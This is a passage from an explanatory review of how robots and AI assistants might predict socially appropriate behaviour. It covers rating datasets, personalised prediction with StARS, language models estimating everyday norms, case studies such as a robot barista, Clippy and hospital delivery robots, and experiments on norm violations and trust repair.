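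Much of GRACE's improvement came from training on the ratings and would have occurred without any explanations. On the scenes with usable explanations, a network that corrected GPT-4o's scores without using them had an error of 1.21 and a correlation of 0.47, compared with 1.09 and 0.57 for the network that used them. This smaller benefit is hard to achieve in a home. The person whose scores the network had to predict wrote each explanation to justify those scores, so a complaint that the robot is too close already reveals a good deal about the score. A real robot would have to obtain the explanation before it acted, and it could ask the person then whether it may vacuum.

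The step that sorts scenes also works poorly. On MannersDB+, the best method had a balanced accuracy of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Human volunteers scored 0.45 on the same task. Doğan and colleagues point out that MannersDB+ has only about three ratings per scene, which is too few to measure disagreement well. On the original collection, which has about 15 ratings per scene, the best method reached 0.64.

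### Predicting one person's rating

Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, dropped the explanations and used each person's other ratings instead. Their method comes from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films to people based on what they and others have liked. In StARS, the raters take the place of the viewers and the scenes take the place of the films. Every film has only one rating per viewer, but every scene here has one for each robot action, so the equation also needs a term for the action:

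ŷ = (p ⊙ (q + h) + h) · r + b<sub>u</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + b

- ŷ is the predicted score that one rater would give one action in one scene.
- p is a list of numbers describing the rater's tastes.
- q is a list describing the scene, learned from the ratings people gave it.
- h is another list describing the scene, which a neural network calculates from visible features such as distances.
- r is a list describing the action.
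- b<sub>u</sub> is the rater's general generosity or strictness.
- b<sub>i</sub> is how favourably people rate actions in this scene in general.
- b is a constant for the whole collection.

The sign ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number to give a new list. The dot does the same, then adds up the results to give a single number. Training sets the numbers in the lists to whatever values predict the ratings best, so nobody decides what they stand for.

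Suppose Ruth and Omar, two of the residents from the earlier example, see a scene in which a robot might vacuum near some people. Each list has two invented numbers.

- The scene: q = (0.2, −0.1) and h = (0.4, 0.3), so q + h = (0.6, 0.2)
- Vacuuming: r = (−1, 0.5)
- Ruth: p = (1.5, 0.5) and b<sub>u</sub> = 0.2
- Omar: p = (−1, 1) and b<sub>u</sub> = −0.15
- The other constants: b<sub>i</sub> = −0.1 and b = 0

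For Ruth, p ⊙ (q + h) is (0.9, 0.1). Adding h gives (1.3, 0.4), and its dot product with r is −1.3 + 0.2 = −1.1. Adding the constants gives a prediction of −1.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −1.0.

For Omar, p ⊙ (q + h) is (−0.6, 0.2). Adding h gives (−0.2, 0.5), and the dot product with r is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. Adding the constants gives a prediction of 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.2.

StARS predicts how many standard deviations a person's rating will be above or below the average score for the action. If vacuuming averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the predictions are 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 for Ruth and 3 + 0.24 = 3.24 for Omar. Ruth generally gives higher ratings than Omar but objects more to this vacuuming. In Kenny's model of how people judge one another, the perceiver effect resembles b<sub>u</sub>, the target effect resembles b<sub>i</sub>, and the relationship effect resembles the part containing p. Kenny's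 model can describe a relationship effect only after somebody has given a rating, whereas StARS is meant to predict it.

MannersDB+ contains 9,238 annotations from 444 raters, where an annotation is one person's set of scores for a scene. (The paper on GRACE mistakenly gives 9,238 as the number of raters.) Ozbey and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the scores from the scene alone, then added StARS to each. They did the same with six networks on SocNav1, for which 12 people gave 9,280 ratings of how acceptable a robot's position was in rooms with people, walls and objects. The table shows the results for the best network on each dataset.

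| Collection | Measure | Scene alone | With StARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MannersDB+ | Error on the five-point scale | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| MannersDB+ | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| SocNav1 | Mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| SocNav1 | Correlation | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On MannersDB+, the predictions of five networks given only the scene had correlations of 0.28 to 0.31 with individual scores, so the choice of network hardly mattered. Adding the rater's identity as an input raised all five correlations to between 0.53 and 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 corresponds to about a third of the variation in scores, compared with about a tenth for 0.31. This improvement is strong evidence that differences between raters are not just carelessness, since random answers would not help to predict a person's next answer. However, most of the variation remains unexplained, and the typical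 error is still more than a point.

The scene alone already accounted for most of the variation in the SocNav1 ratings, presumably because people largely agree that a robot should not block a doorway or brush against someone. This left little room for improvement, so the absolute gains on SocNav1 are small. In proportion, StARS reduced the squared error by about a quarter on both collections.

Ozbey and colleagues split the data by annotation, using about 80% for training and the rest for testing. A typical rater in MannersDB+ judged about 21 scenes, so roughly 17 of their ratings would be in the training data and four in the test data. The results therefore show how well StARS predicts further ratings by people it already has ratings from, but not how it would do with a new user, who has no values for p and b<sub>u</sub>.

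If the designer set these to zero, the prediction for vacuuming in the invented scene would be h · r + b<sub>i</sub> + b = −0.25 − 0.1 = −0.35, or about 2.6 on the rating scale. That is too high for Ruth and too low for Omar. A few ratings from the new user might correct it quickly, since accuracy rose fastest when the researchers added training data to a small set. But they removed ratings at random, so they didn't test the case where one person has given three ratings and everyone else has given many.

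The comparison also combines two kinds of personal difference. A lenient rater scores nearly everything higher, which affects how the robot should interpret the scores but not which action it should choose. Particular tastes, such as Ruth's dislike of this vacuuming, can change the choice. Ozbey and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement comes from each.

### Language models as judges of everyday norms

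StARS needs thousands of ratings of robots, but a language model has already learned about what people find rude, kind or odd from a vast amount of text. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how much of this knowledge a model can express as ratings. They extended Price and Bouffard's design from the 1970s to 37 behaviours in 15 situations, and 555 Americans rated a random selection of the combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. They then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each combination.

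GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. They were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the models had to estimate the average rating while the participants gave their own. Someone who dislikes selfies may know that others don't mind them. Strimling and colleagues argue that a judgement of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of a shared standard, but the success of StARS suggests that personal differences are too large to ignore. A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gave 320 people the same task as the models, and the models still clearly beat the average person.

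GPT-4.5 rated some behaviours much lower than people did. Americans gave reading in church an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. It may have treated reading as a private pastime, whereas participants probably thought of hymns and scripture. Mumbling at the cinema received 4.00 from people and 1.27 from GPT-4.5, and the three later models also underrated it by at least two points. Mumbling is the least disturbing way to say something in a cinema, though it generally sounds bad.

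Averaging does not remove such shared mistakes. If 25 people each miss by about 2 points in unrelated directions, the average of their estimates will miss by only about 2/√25 = 0.4 points. But if 25 models all underrate mumbling at the cinema, their average will underrate it too. The follow-up study found that combining several models helped little, combining people helped a great deal, and mixed groups of people and models did best. A designer checking a language model's judgement should therefore ask a few people before asking another model.

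Language models are less successful at estimating how norms differ between countries than at estimating American norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in the survey of 90 societies described earlier. All four models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a particular behaviour in a particular situation, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about courtship customs.

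Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closest to those they gave for the United States, though in one case they were second closest. A robot relying on one of these models would correctly judge that people should be quiet in a library, but it would be much less reliable in judging how strict a particular country is. Because most survey participants were students, the researchers also asked GPT-5 specifically about students, but its answers were hardly more accurate.

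### Choosing what to do next in a video

Estimating a rating for "reading in church" is easier than watching a situation develop and deciding what to do. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the harder task with 1,853 questions about short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions, and then the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. Helping at once would be cooperative but might leave two people stuck, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

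The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. In a sample of 100 tasks, more than 70% of the models' errors came from faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene. Showing GPT-4o five similar solved examples before each question raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, which suggests that a lack of relevant comparisons limited it more than poor perception did.

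The gap between people and models partly results from how the researchers built the test. They removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and two people had to validate each remaining answer, with the researchers settling any disagreements. This favours questions that are hard for models and that people agree on. The models tested are also old. GPT-4o did far worse than current models in Kim and colleagues' simulated homes, so the EgoNormia scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

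A model designed for robots is not necessarily better at social judgement. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER on recordings of people interacting with robots. It was better than GPT-4o-mini at telling whether the robot had made an error or acted competently, but worse at detailed judgements of social qualities. Weiner and Korpan suggest that errors are more directly visible, while the other judgements require inferring what a person is thinking or feeling. They caution that the two models come from different families, so specialisation for robots may not be the cause of the difference.

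### The factors missing from the ratings

A program can learn how a factor affects appropriateness only if the data contain some information about that factor. The following table compares what the collections record about each of the five factors.

| Collection | Type of action | Situation | Individual circumstances | Relations | Customary standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | 16 robot actions | One living room, with distances, directions and music | Child or adult; number of people on the sofa | Who stands in a group | Not recorded |
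| MannersDB+ | Nine robot actions | As above | As above, plus the rater's identity | As above | Not recorded |
| SocNav1 | Robot's position and movement | Rooms with people and objects | Rater's identity | Who is interacting with whom | Not recorded |
| Strimling and colleagues' ratings | 37 human behaviours | 15 situations | Averaged out | Implied by some situations, such as a date | United States |
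| Survey of 90 societies | 15 human behaviours | Ten situations | Averaged out | Implied by some situations | Society |
| EgoNormia | Possible next steps | About 100 settings | Whatever the video shows | Whatever the video shows | American annotators |

All the collections cover the type of action and the situation, though only within one room. They cover relations least well. MANNERS-DB describes a scene with 29 numbers, which would be the same for Ines's daughter and her neighbour if they sat in the same chair, so a robot could not learn from these data to treat them differently. The purpose of an action is also missing, so a robot that vacuums up broken glass beside a toddler would be scored like one that vacuums up crumbs.

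The robot datasets also record individual circumstances mainly for the raters. StARS distinguishes between individual raters but does not specify the preferences, hearing problems or moods of the people in its pictures. The raters of MANNERS-DB were a varied group of English speakers who were not told the household's customary standards, such as whether it vacuumed on Sundays. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that country and scenario changed judgements more than the age or gender of the people involved. They also found considerable disagreement within countries, so adding nationality to the data would not be enough.

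### From a predicted score to an appropriate action

To act on a prediction, a robot has to combine it with its other aims. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that shows a model the robot's surroundings and asks how the robot should move. The system converts the recommendation into a social cost, which a conventional route planner adds to the other costs of each possible movement. The robot can then take a longer route to avoid passing between two people who are talking. But because the costs are added, it could still pass between them if that saved enough time.

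Accuracy in predicting scores is also an imperfect guide to how well a program chooses actions. Suppose Ines would give waiting a 4 and speaking a 2. One program predicts 2.5 for waiting and 1.5 for speaking, and another predicts 2.9 and 3.1. Both have an error of about 1.1, much the same as StARS, but a robot using the first program would wait and one using the second would speak. Ozbey and colleagues wanted to improve how actions are selected, but they measured only how well the scores were predicted. A more direct test would be to let the program choose an action and then ask the person how appropriate it was.

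Averages can also mislead because they count all errors of the same size equally. Overrating the announcement of someone's medical condition by two points could do much more harm than overrating a polite cough by the same amount. A program may also predict correctly that most raters approve of something unfair. Rezaei and colleagues stress that their benchmark describes norms rather than prescribing them, and they warn against using it for decisions with ethical or safety implications without extensive human oversight.

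Ratings of people may also not apply to machines. The language models' best results are for judging human behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview. In the money-sharing experiment in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, participants rated the machine lower than a person for eight of the eleven possible divisions. A robot that judges human manners very well may therefore still be too confident that its own actions are appropriate.

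Accurate predictions show that judgements of appropriateness are regular enough to learn, both across a population and, to a lesser extent, for an individual. Whether or not prediction amounts to understanding, it is useful, because a robot could wait or ask when an action's predicted score is low. But a person affected by an action may judge it differently from someone who rated a picture of it, and may react in ways that change the situation. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that social intelligence includes anticipating who will respond to a broken norm and how, which a score from 1 to 5 does not express.

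Ozbey and colleagues suggest that a robot could start with the crowd's ratings and then learn from its user's corrections and interruptions. A resident who tells the robot to stop vacuuming gives it a clear signal. If she says nothing, she may be content or too polite to complain in front of her guests. A robot that counted every silence as approval would learn to keep vacuuming in both cases.

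## Assistive and social robots in use

A robot that learns from its user's corrections makes its first mistakes in front of that user. Designers would rather find these mistakes beforehand, or at least understand afterward what went wrong. Bellon and colleagues propose using the five factors for both purposes. They applied the factors to other researchers' experiments and to one notorious piece of software. Four of these cases have enough evidence to check their diagnosis.

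### The barista that comments on its guests

In *A Robot Barista Comments on its Clients*, Hedaoo, Williams and colleagues (2019) filmed two people meeting in a café for a first date, a job interview or a talk about sharing a flat. A small humanoid robot called Nao, behind the counter, then made one of 24 comments, such as telling the guests that they looked happy or telling one of them that the other had a clean criminal record. The combinations made 288 videos, for which the researchers collected 4,608 ratings online. These were divided among four questions, so each video received only four ratings of appropriateness. The table gives effect sizes for three of the questions.

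| What varied | Appropriate | Polite | Respectful of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the comment was positive, neutral or negative | .109 | .236 | .024 |
| Where the robot had apparently got its information | .095 | .087 | .225 |
| Whom it addressed | .047 | .062 | .121 |
| Kind of meeting | .031 | .001 | .001 |

The figures don't support Bellon and colleagues' conclusion that individual circumstances and relations were particularly influential here, which they based on how judgements depended on the guests' roles and familiarity. Of the four things the experiment varied, the kind of meeting was the closest to a relation, and it mattered least for appropriateness. What the robot said and how it knew mattered most, which makes the type of action the leading factor. All the effects may also be weaker than they look. The published test statistics imply that the tone of the comment explained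 only about 3% of the variation in individual ratings of appropriateness, so the researchers probably calculated the larger figures from each video's average.

Hedaoo and colleagues varied whether the scripted meeting was going well, and this significantly affected only how considerate the robot seemed. Bellon and colleagues say that the judgements varied with the participants' mood, but Hedaoo and colleagues did not vary anyone's mood.

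A robot barista has to recognise a job interview between guests in order to keep quiet during it. The guests' conversation is the most obvious evidence, but people disliked comments that came from listening to the conversation, as well as database searches. They minded comments on body language least. The robot could therefore use posture and facial expression to detect that two people are absorbed in each other, without knowing why. If it listened only to decide when to stay silent, it might never offend anybody, but only because the guests wouldn't know it was listening.

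In a follow-up, 20 people played one of the guests themselves. One said that even a negative remark from the robot was better addressed to them than made about them in their presence. The kind of meeting had no significant effect this time, though 20 people are too few to rule one out. Another participant suggested that a robot which had known the guests for a while, or worked in the same building, could say more. The experiment did not vary this relation between the robot and the guests, so relations may matter more in a real café than they did in the videos.

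Long-term use also makes individual circumstances easier to see. In *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) followed people who used a robot barista in everyday life. Their trust in the robot and their earlier attitudes were associated with how useful, adaptable and likeable they found it. Trust could be a result of these judgments as well as a cause, since people have a reason to trust a machine that makes good coffee.

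### Who may touch whom

In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Hoffmann studied how people judge touch between humans and robots. People found a touch on the back or the legs more appropriate from a robot than from a human stranger. They preferred to start the contact themselves, and found touch less appropriate with larger, more mechanical robots.

Bellon and colleagues treat relations as the main factor and customary standards as a secondary one, since touching strangers breaks a norm. But a designer who had applied the human norm to the robot would have got the comparison wrong. Knowing that relations matter doesn't settle whether a robot counts as a stranger, a tool or something else. Perhaps people tolerate a robot's hand on the back because they don't suspect it of wanting anything.

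An earlier experiment suggests that the apparent purpose of an action matters a good deal. In 2011 Chen, King, Thomaz and Kemp had a robotic nurse touch and wipe the forearms of 56 people. The movement was always the same, but the robot told some participants that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. People responded significantly better when told it was cleaning. In the model's terms, the responses differed because of intention, which is part of the type of action.

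Bellon and colleagues infer from Hoffmann's results that humans should initiate any touch. That rule is sensible for a handshake, but it would rule out a robot that washes someone who can't reach out to it. Such a robot would need to detect whether the person has agreed, whether they are pulling away, and where they are sore. A spoken warning is a poor substitute for agreement. In the forearm experiment, people tended to respond slightly better without a warning, although that result was inconclusive. Unlike a question, a warning also gives the patient nothing to decide.

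### A robot coming down the hallway

Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey ran the hallway study that found accepted distances of 0.8 metres in front and 0.4 metres at the side. They used a prototype transporter robot with a display that could show a human face. People wanted it to keep further away when it drove faster. A human-like design reduced the accepted sideways distance by 0.1 metres but made no significant difference in front. Because individuals differed so much, the researchers recommended 1.1 metres in front and 0.6 metres at the side for a first meeting.

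Bellon and colleagues explain these distances without mentioning the type of action, although the robot's speed is part of how it acts and clearly changed the result.

A robot can't always keep the recommended distance. Suppose a care home has a corridor 1.6 metres wide, the robot is 0.6 metres wide and a resident takes up 0.5 metres. If both keep right against opposite walls, the gap between them is:

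1.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5 metres

That is more than people accepted on average but less than the researchers recommended for a first meeting. The robot has to do something other than keep its distance, such as slow down or wait in a doorway until the resident has passed.

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, deal with such choices more systematically. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the people and robots around it are no worse off, or even better off. They name seven things it should aim for: safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell where it is going), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of others, and willingness to take the initiative. An eighth principle, context, determines how much each of the seven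 counts. In its simplest form, this could be written as:

score = w<sub>1</sub> × safety + w<sub>2</sub> × comfort + … + w<sub>7</sub> × initiative

Each weight w changes with the context. For example, the weight on politeness falls when a robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. Safety probably needs a veto rather than a place in the sum, for the same reason medical privacy did.

The guidelines distinguish five kinds of context, and each has a counterpart among the five factors.

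| Context | Example or meaning | Nearest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Societies have different norms | Customary standards |
| Diversity | People with different abilities or histories need different treatment | Individual circumstances |
| Environmental | A robot may drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same layout | Situation |
| Task | A hospital robot may carry either mail or emergency equipment | Type of action |
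| Interpersonal | People may be walking alone, moving as a group or standing in conversation | Relations |

Francis and colleagues developed their scheme from discussions among navigation researchers at a 2022 symposium. They arrived at much the same headings as the five factors, which is some evidence that the factors divide the problem sensibly. The match is weakest for relations, because the interpersonal context mainly covers who is with whom and would not distinguish a resident's old friend from the director of the home.

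Unlike the FASA model, the guidelines let the designer assign weights, but they don't supply them. Somebody still has to decide how close to a patient the emergency robot may drive. The inputs are fairly easy to measure. Ordinary sensors can measure distance, speed and the width of a corridor, and a camera can often show whether two people are talking.

Distance seems to deserve heavy weight. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe navigation research by Garcia and colleagues in which people's trust fell more after a robot entered their personal space than after it stopped abruptly or turned a corner badly. An engineer might well have thought the bad turn was more serious.

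### Clippy and its successors

From the late 1990s, Microsoft Office included Clippy, an animated paperclip known for offering help when someone began a letter. Many users found it rude, though the help was free and they could decline it.

Whitworth (2005), in *Polite computing*, explained why. He defined politeness as giving another party control over the choices in an interaction, where nothing requires this and the other party wants the control and is entitled to it. A pop-up window takes control away, even if only for as long as it takes to close it. Whitworth derived four rules for polite software:

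- Respect the user's choices.
- Disclose yourself, so that the user knows who is acting.
- Offer useful choices.
- Remember past choices.

Clippy was easy to notice, so it met the disclosure rule well enough. It broke the other rules by interrupting unasked, offering help people didn't need, and reappearing after they dismissed it.

Bellon and colleagues attribute Clippy's failure to two factors: the situation, because people were dealing with software on a screen, and customary standards, because conversation has rules about interrupting. In an account on Gizmodo, Clifford Nass, one of the two researchers behind the experiment on politeness to computers, instead criticized Clippy for repeating the same unhelpful answers when users rephrased their questions, and for never learning their names or preferences however long they worked together. In the model, these complaints fall under two other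 factors, individual circumstances and relations.

Teaching Clippy about its users would have been expensive, so Nass made it side with them against a scapegoat instead. When its help failed, the redesigned Clippy joined users in complaining about Microsoft's help system. People liked this version much better, though it was no better at detecting when they wanted help. This supports Nass's choice to improve Clippy's relation with the user, but it also shows that people can warm to an assistant that still interrupts them for no good reason.

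To avoid Clippy's original mistake, an assistant would have to detect whether someone is stuck or just thinking, and track how often they have refused its help. Refusals are easy to record, so ignoring them was less excusable than misjudging whether someone was stuck.

Current assistants have more information than earlier ones and can do more without being asked. Amazon's Alexa has a feature called Hunches, which can point out that a light is still on when the owner says good night and offer to turn it off. Since 2021, owners have been able to let Alexa act on some hunches without asking. This fits Whitworth's rules fairly well, because the user decides in advance how much control to give away. But the person who turned the feature on may not be the one it affects, for example if Alexa turns off the kitchen light while someone else is reading there.

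ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, does research overnight, based partly on earlier chats, and presents the results in the morning. It doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and it remembers far more than Clippy did. Whitworth wanted software to remember people's choices, but his fourth rule doesn't cover the difficulty that can arise when a chatbot also remembers their worries. Someone who asked about a lump last night may not want an article about it on the screen at breakfast, where their children can see it.

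Whom an assistant works for also affects whether its actions are appropriate. *Social Computing*, a chapter on polite software, distinguishes programs that represent somebody else, such as a company, from assistants that work for the user they are dealing with. A voice assistant that answers a question and then recommends a purchase acts in both roles. The recommendation may be polite and relevant, but the listener can't tell whether it was made for their benefit or the company's. Designers should therefore make the assistant disclose the company's interest.

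### Where the people concerned disagree

Robots in daily use have to satisfy several groups at once. Hedaoo and colleagues mention Fabio, a robot that a Scottish supermarket stopped using after a week. Shoppers deliberately avoided it, but the staff cried when it was taken away. Presumably the staff had come to see it as a sort of colleague, while shoppers saw an unfamiliar robot that couldn't understand them.

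Staff in the same hospital can also disagree about a robot. In 2008 Mutlu and Forlizzi published a field study of a hospital delivery robot. Staff on the medical units, which included cancer patients, resisted it. They had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot broke down in crowded, cluttered corridors. They also thought it made more work for them than it saved. Staff on the wards for mothers and newborn babies made the robot part of their work and social life.

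The robot performed the same task in both places, so the situation explains most of the difference. Relations probably contributed, since people treat a machine more kindly once they consider it part of the team. The workload has no obvious place in the model, though it could go under individual circumstances or the situation. Today's robots navigate clutter better than the one in this study, but they can still arrive while a nurse is dealing with an emergency.

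Relatives also apply their own standards. In the field test with families, the parents wanted the robot to adapt to their children everywhere, even in the banks and hospitals where the other adults thought it should adapt to adults. Neither group was mistaken about the place, and Bellon and colleagues reasonably conclude that the parents' role outweighed the setting in their judgments. But a hospital cannot use this result to decide how a robot should behave in a waiting room that contains both groups, and averaging their opinions would produce a robot whose manner suits neither children nor adults.

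Francis and colleagues report that, according to researchers at their symposium, people unfamiliar with robots accepted fewer errors than robot researchers did. The researchers in turn accepted fewer than the "robot wranglers" who look after the machines every day. These reports are anecdotal, but other studies of familiarity are consistent with them. A team that tests its robot on its own members is therefore likely to overlook things that a first-time visitor will mind.

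### What people do with a broken expectation

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory to explain how people react when someone stands unexpectedly close or far away. People expect certain behaviour from a particular partner in a particular setting. When the partner behaves differently, people pay more attention to that person and work out what the behaviour means and whether they like it. Their opinion of the partner affects this judgement, so a friend's hand on the shoulder may be welcome where a stranger's is not. Some violations have good effects, as when an unexpected compliment from a shy colleague pleases people more than one from somebody who gives compliments often.

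In *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour*, Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2025) had 62 people play a scavenger hunt against a robot called Fetch. The participants took turns with the robot to find objects in a laboratory, and believed they would earn $2 for each object they found. The robot behaved well with half of the participants, but with the others it rammed boxes marked "Fragile", used up part of the participant's turn, made a loud noise where everyone was supposed to be quiet, and finally stole a cup from the participant's tray.

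Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a thesis on the same experiment, gives the scores.

| Measure (range) | Robot that behaved well | Robot that broke norms | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |

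The rude and polite robots differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in discomfort, and by about half a standard deviation each in trust and enjoyment. The later article reports that people also saw the rude robot as less competent, but in the thesis that difference was not significant. People seem to have thought the rude robot was nearly as competent as the polite one and no colder.

The robot's behavior also affected who won. The well-behaved robot could find at most three of its five objects, so its opponents usually beat it. The badly behaved robot got the other two by ramming the boxes and stealing the cup, and often won by one object. Some of the participants' lost trust and enjoyment may therefore come from losing and from believing that the theft had cost them $2. Their severity ratings partly fit this explanation. Theft had by far the clearest result, but participants also rated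 the noise as severe, though it cost them no money.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* describes another experiment, in which 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or stretched its hand. They reacted emotionally to all three kinds of bad behaviour, but only cheating made them talk to the robot more. Cheating calls for a reply because the player can still dispute the score.

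A robot's appearance and manner also raise expectations. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper, which either gestured, nodded and made eye contact or kept still. The researchers explain in Fortune (2026) that fifty people took part and that the robot sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. These errors reduced trust in both versions of the robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the loss of trust reduced the robot's influence on people's decisions only when the robot was expressive.

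Expectancy violations theory would predict this, since a robot that nods along gives people reason to think it is listening. But the study can't show how much of the damage came from bad manners, because the errors combined rude interruptions with bad advice. People have good reason to ignore a partner whose suggestions make no sense, even if it is polite.

### Apologies and other repairs

Robots usually respond to their mistakes with words, which do little to repair trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of trust repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood considers it practically meaningless.

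Trust is harder to restore after repeated mistakes. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, 240 people worked with a robot that kept making mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) reports that none of these responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after the third mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than when it has offered a simpler repair. An assistant that promises not to interrupt again should therefore have some way to keep that promise.

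Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Participants rated robots that acknowledged the failure higher than those that carried on, even when the robot could say only that something might have gone wrong. Every robot that acknowledged a failure also apologised for it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing awareness from the effect of apologising. Still, it suggests that the conference robot that struck a visitor would have done better to stop and say something, even if it couldn't tell what it had hit.

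People also coped better with one recurring fault than with a different fault each time. Varied faults lowered their opinion of the robot's intelligence more, particularly at the second failure. This again fits the theory, since a familiar fault becomes part of what people expect. A resident may get used to a robot that always speaks too early, but not to one that speaks too early on Monday, blocks the door on Tuesday and uses the wrong name on Wednesday.

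After a robot fails, compensation may repair trust better than words do. In an online experiment reported in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), people worked with a robot that repeatedly let them down. Compensation increased their trust and willingness to work with it more than an apology, denial, explanation or silence did. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation. Both studies distinguish failures of ability from moral failures, and the first found that moral failures reduced people's willingness to continue more.

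Compensation is easiest where the loss is easy to measure. Fetch could have given the cup back. A robot that had announced Ines's heart tablet to her neighbour could offer her nothing equivalent, because the neighbour would still know. The repair experiments mostly concern shared tasks, such as puzzles, in which a mistake loses time or points, so they are weaker evidence about embarrassment, where drawing attention to the mistake may make it worse. A widow whom a robot has addressed by her late husband's name does not need a long explanation of its database error.

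Repair can conflict with Whitworth's first rule. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Lane and colleagues in which robots restored more trust when they corrected their own mistakes without asking than when they waited for approval. That makes sense for a misplaced puzzle piece, but a robot that has tidied away someone's letters should probably ask before putting them back, because its mistake showed that it doesn't know where they belong.

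### Predictions made before the event

Bellon and colleagues assigned factors to these four cases after the results were known, so none of the assignments counts as a prediction. Some were doubtful even as descriptions.

Their imaginary reminder robot is a better test because they described it in 2022, before Tuttösí and colleagues published their results from real care homes. The 2022 description listed residents' physical and cognitive states as individual circumstances that could affect the appropriate volume and speed of speech. The real robot's first serious problem was that it spoke too fast, and its voice was often too quiet in groups. The checklist had therefore covered two real problems in advance, but it gave no indication that a normal speaking speed would fail or how much slower the robot should speak. An experienced carer would probably have raised the issues of speed and volume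 without a model.

The same exercise worked less well for consequences. Bellon and colleagues thought the worst outcome would be residents ignoring the robot and missing the activity, which left some leeway for inappropriate behaviour. Research on repeated mistakes suggests that this leeway does not last. Residents who have learned to ignore the robot's announcements about activities such as bingo may also ignore more important ones, such as a fire drill.

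The model also doesn't predict the result with Pepper. A designer who went through the five factors might have added nods and eye contact to make the robot more appropriate, without any warning that these would make its errors more damaging. Expectancy violations theory does predict this effect. Bellon and colleagues include the theory in their book, among their perspectives on relations, but their checklist doesn't use it to make predictions.

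It would not be difficult to test the checklist fairly. Two teams could receive the same plan for a care-home robot, with only one team also receiving the five factors, and each could predict what residents, staff and relatives would object to. After the robot had worked there for six months, someone could compare the predictions with the actual complaints, counting both correct predictions and false alarms.

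## Objections to machines that judge social appropriateness

Some people think that a machine should not judge what is appropriate at all, and even a checklist that predicted every complaint about a care-home robot would not satisfy them. Some of the most thorough objections come from researchers in the field. Bellon and colleagues end their book with a chapter of doubts about the machines it describes. In 2024 three of them, Gransche, Bellon and Nähr-Wagener, collected essays in *Technik sozialisieren? / Technology Socialisation?* on whether anyone can or should teach machines to behave, as parents teach children.

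### Tact and broken rules

A host has no rule for when to copy a guest who has picked up the wrong fork. The philosophers Helmuth Plessner and Hans-Georg Gadamer called the ability to judge such things tact. Gadamer thought that people acquire it through practice and upbringing and cannot derive it from general principles.

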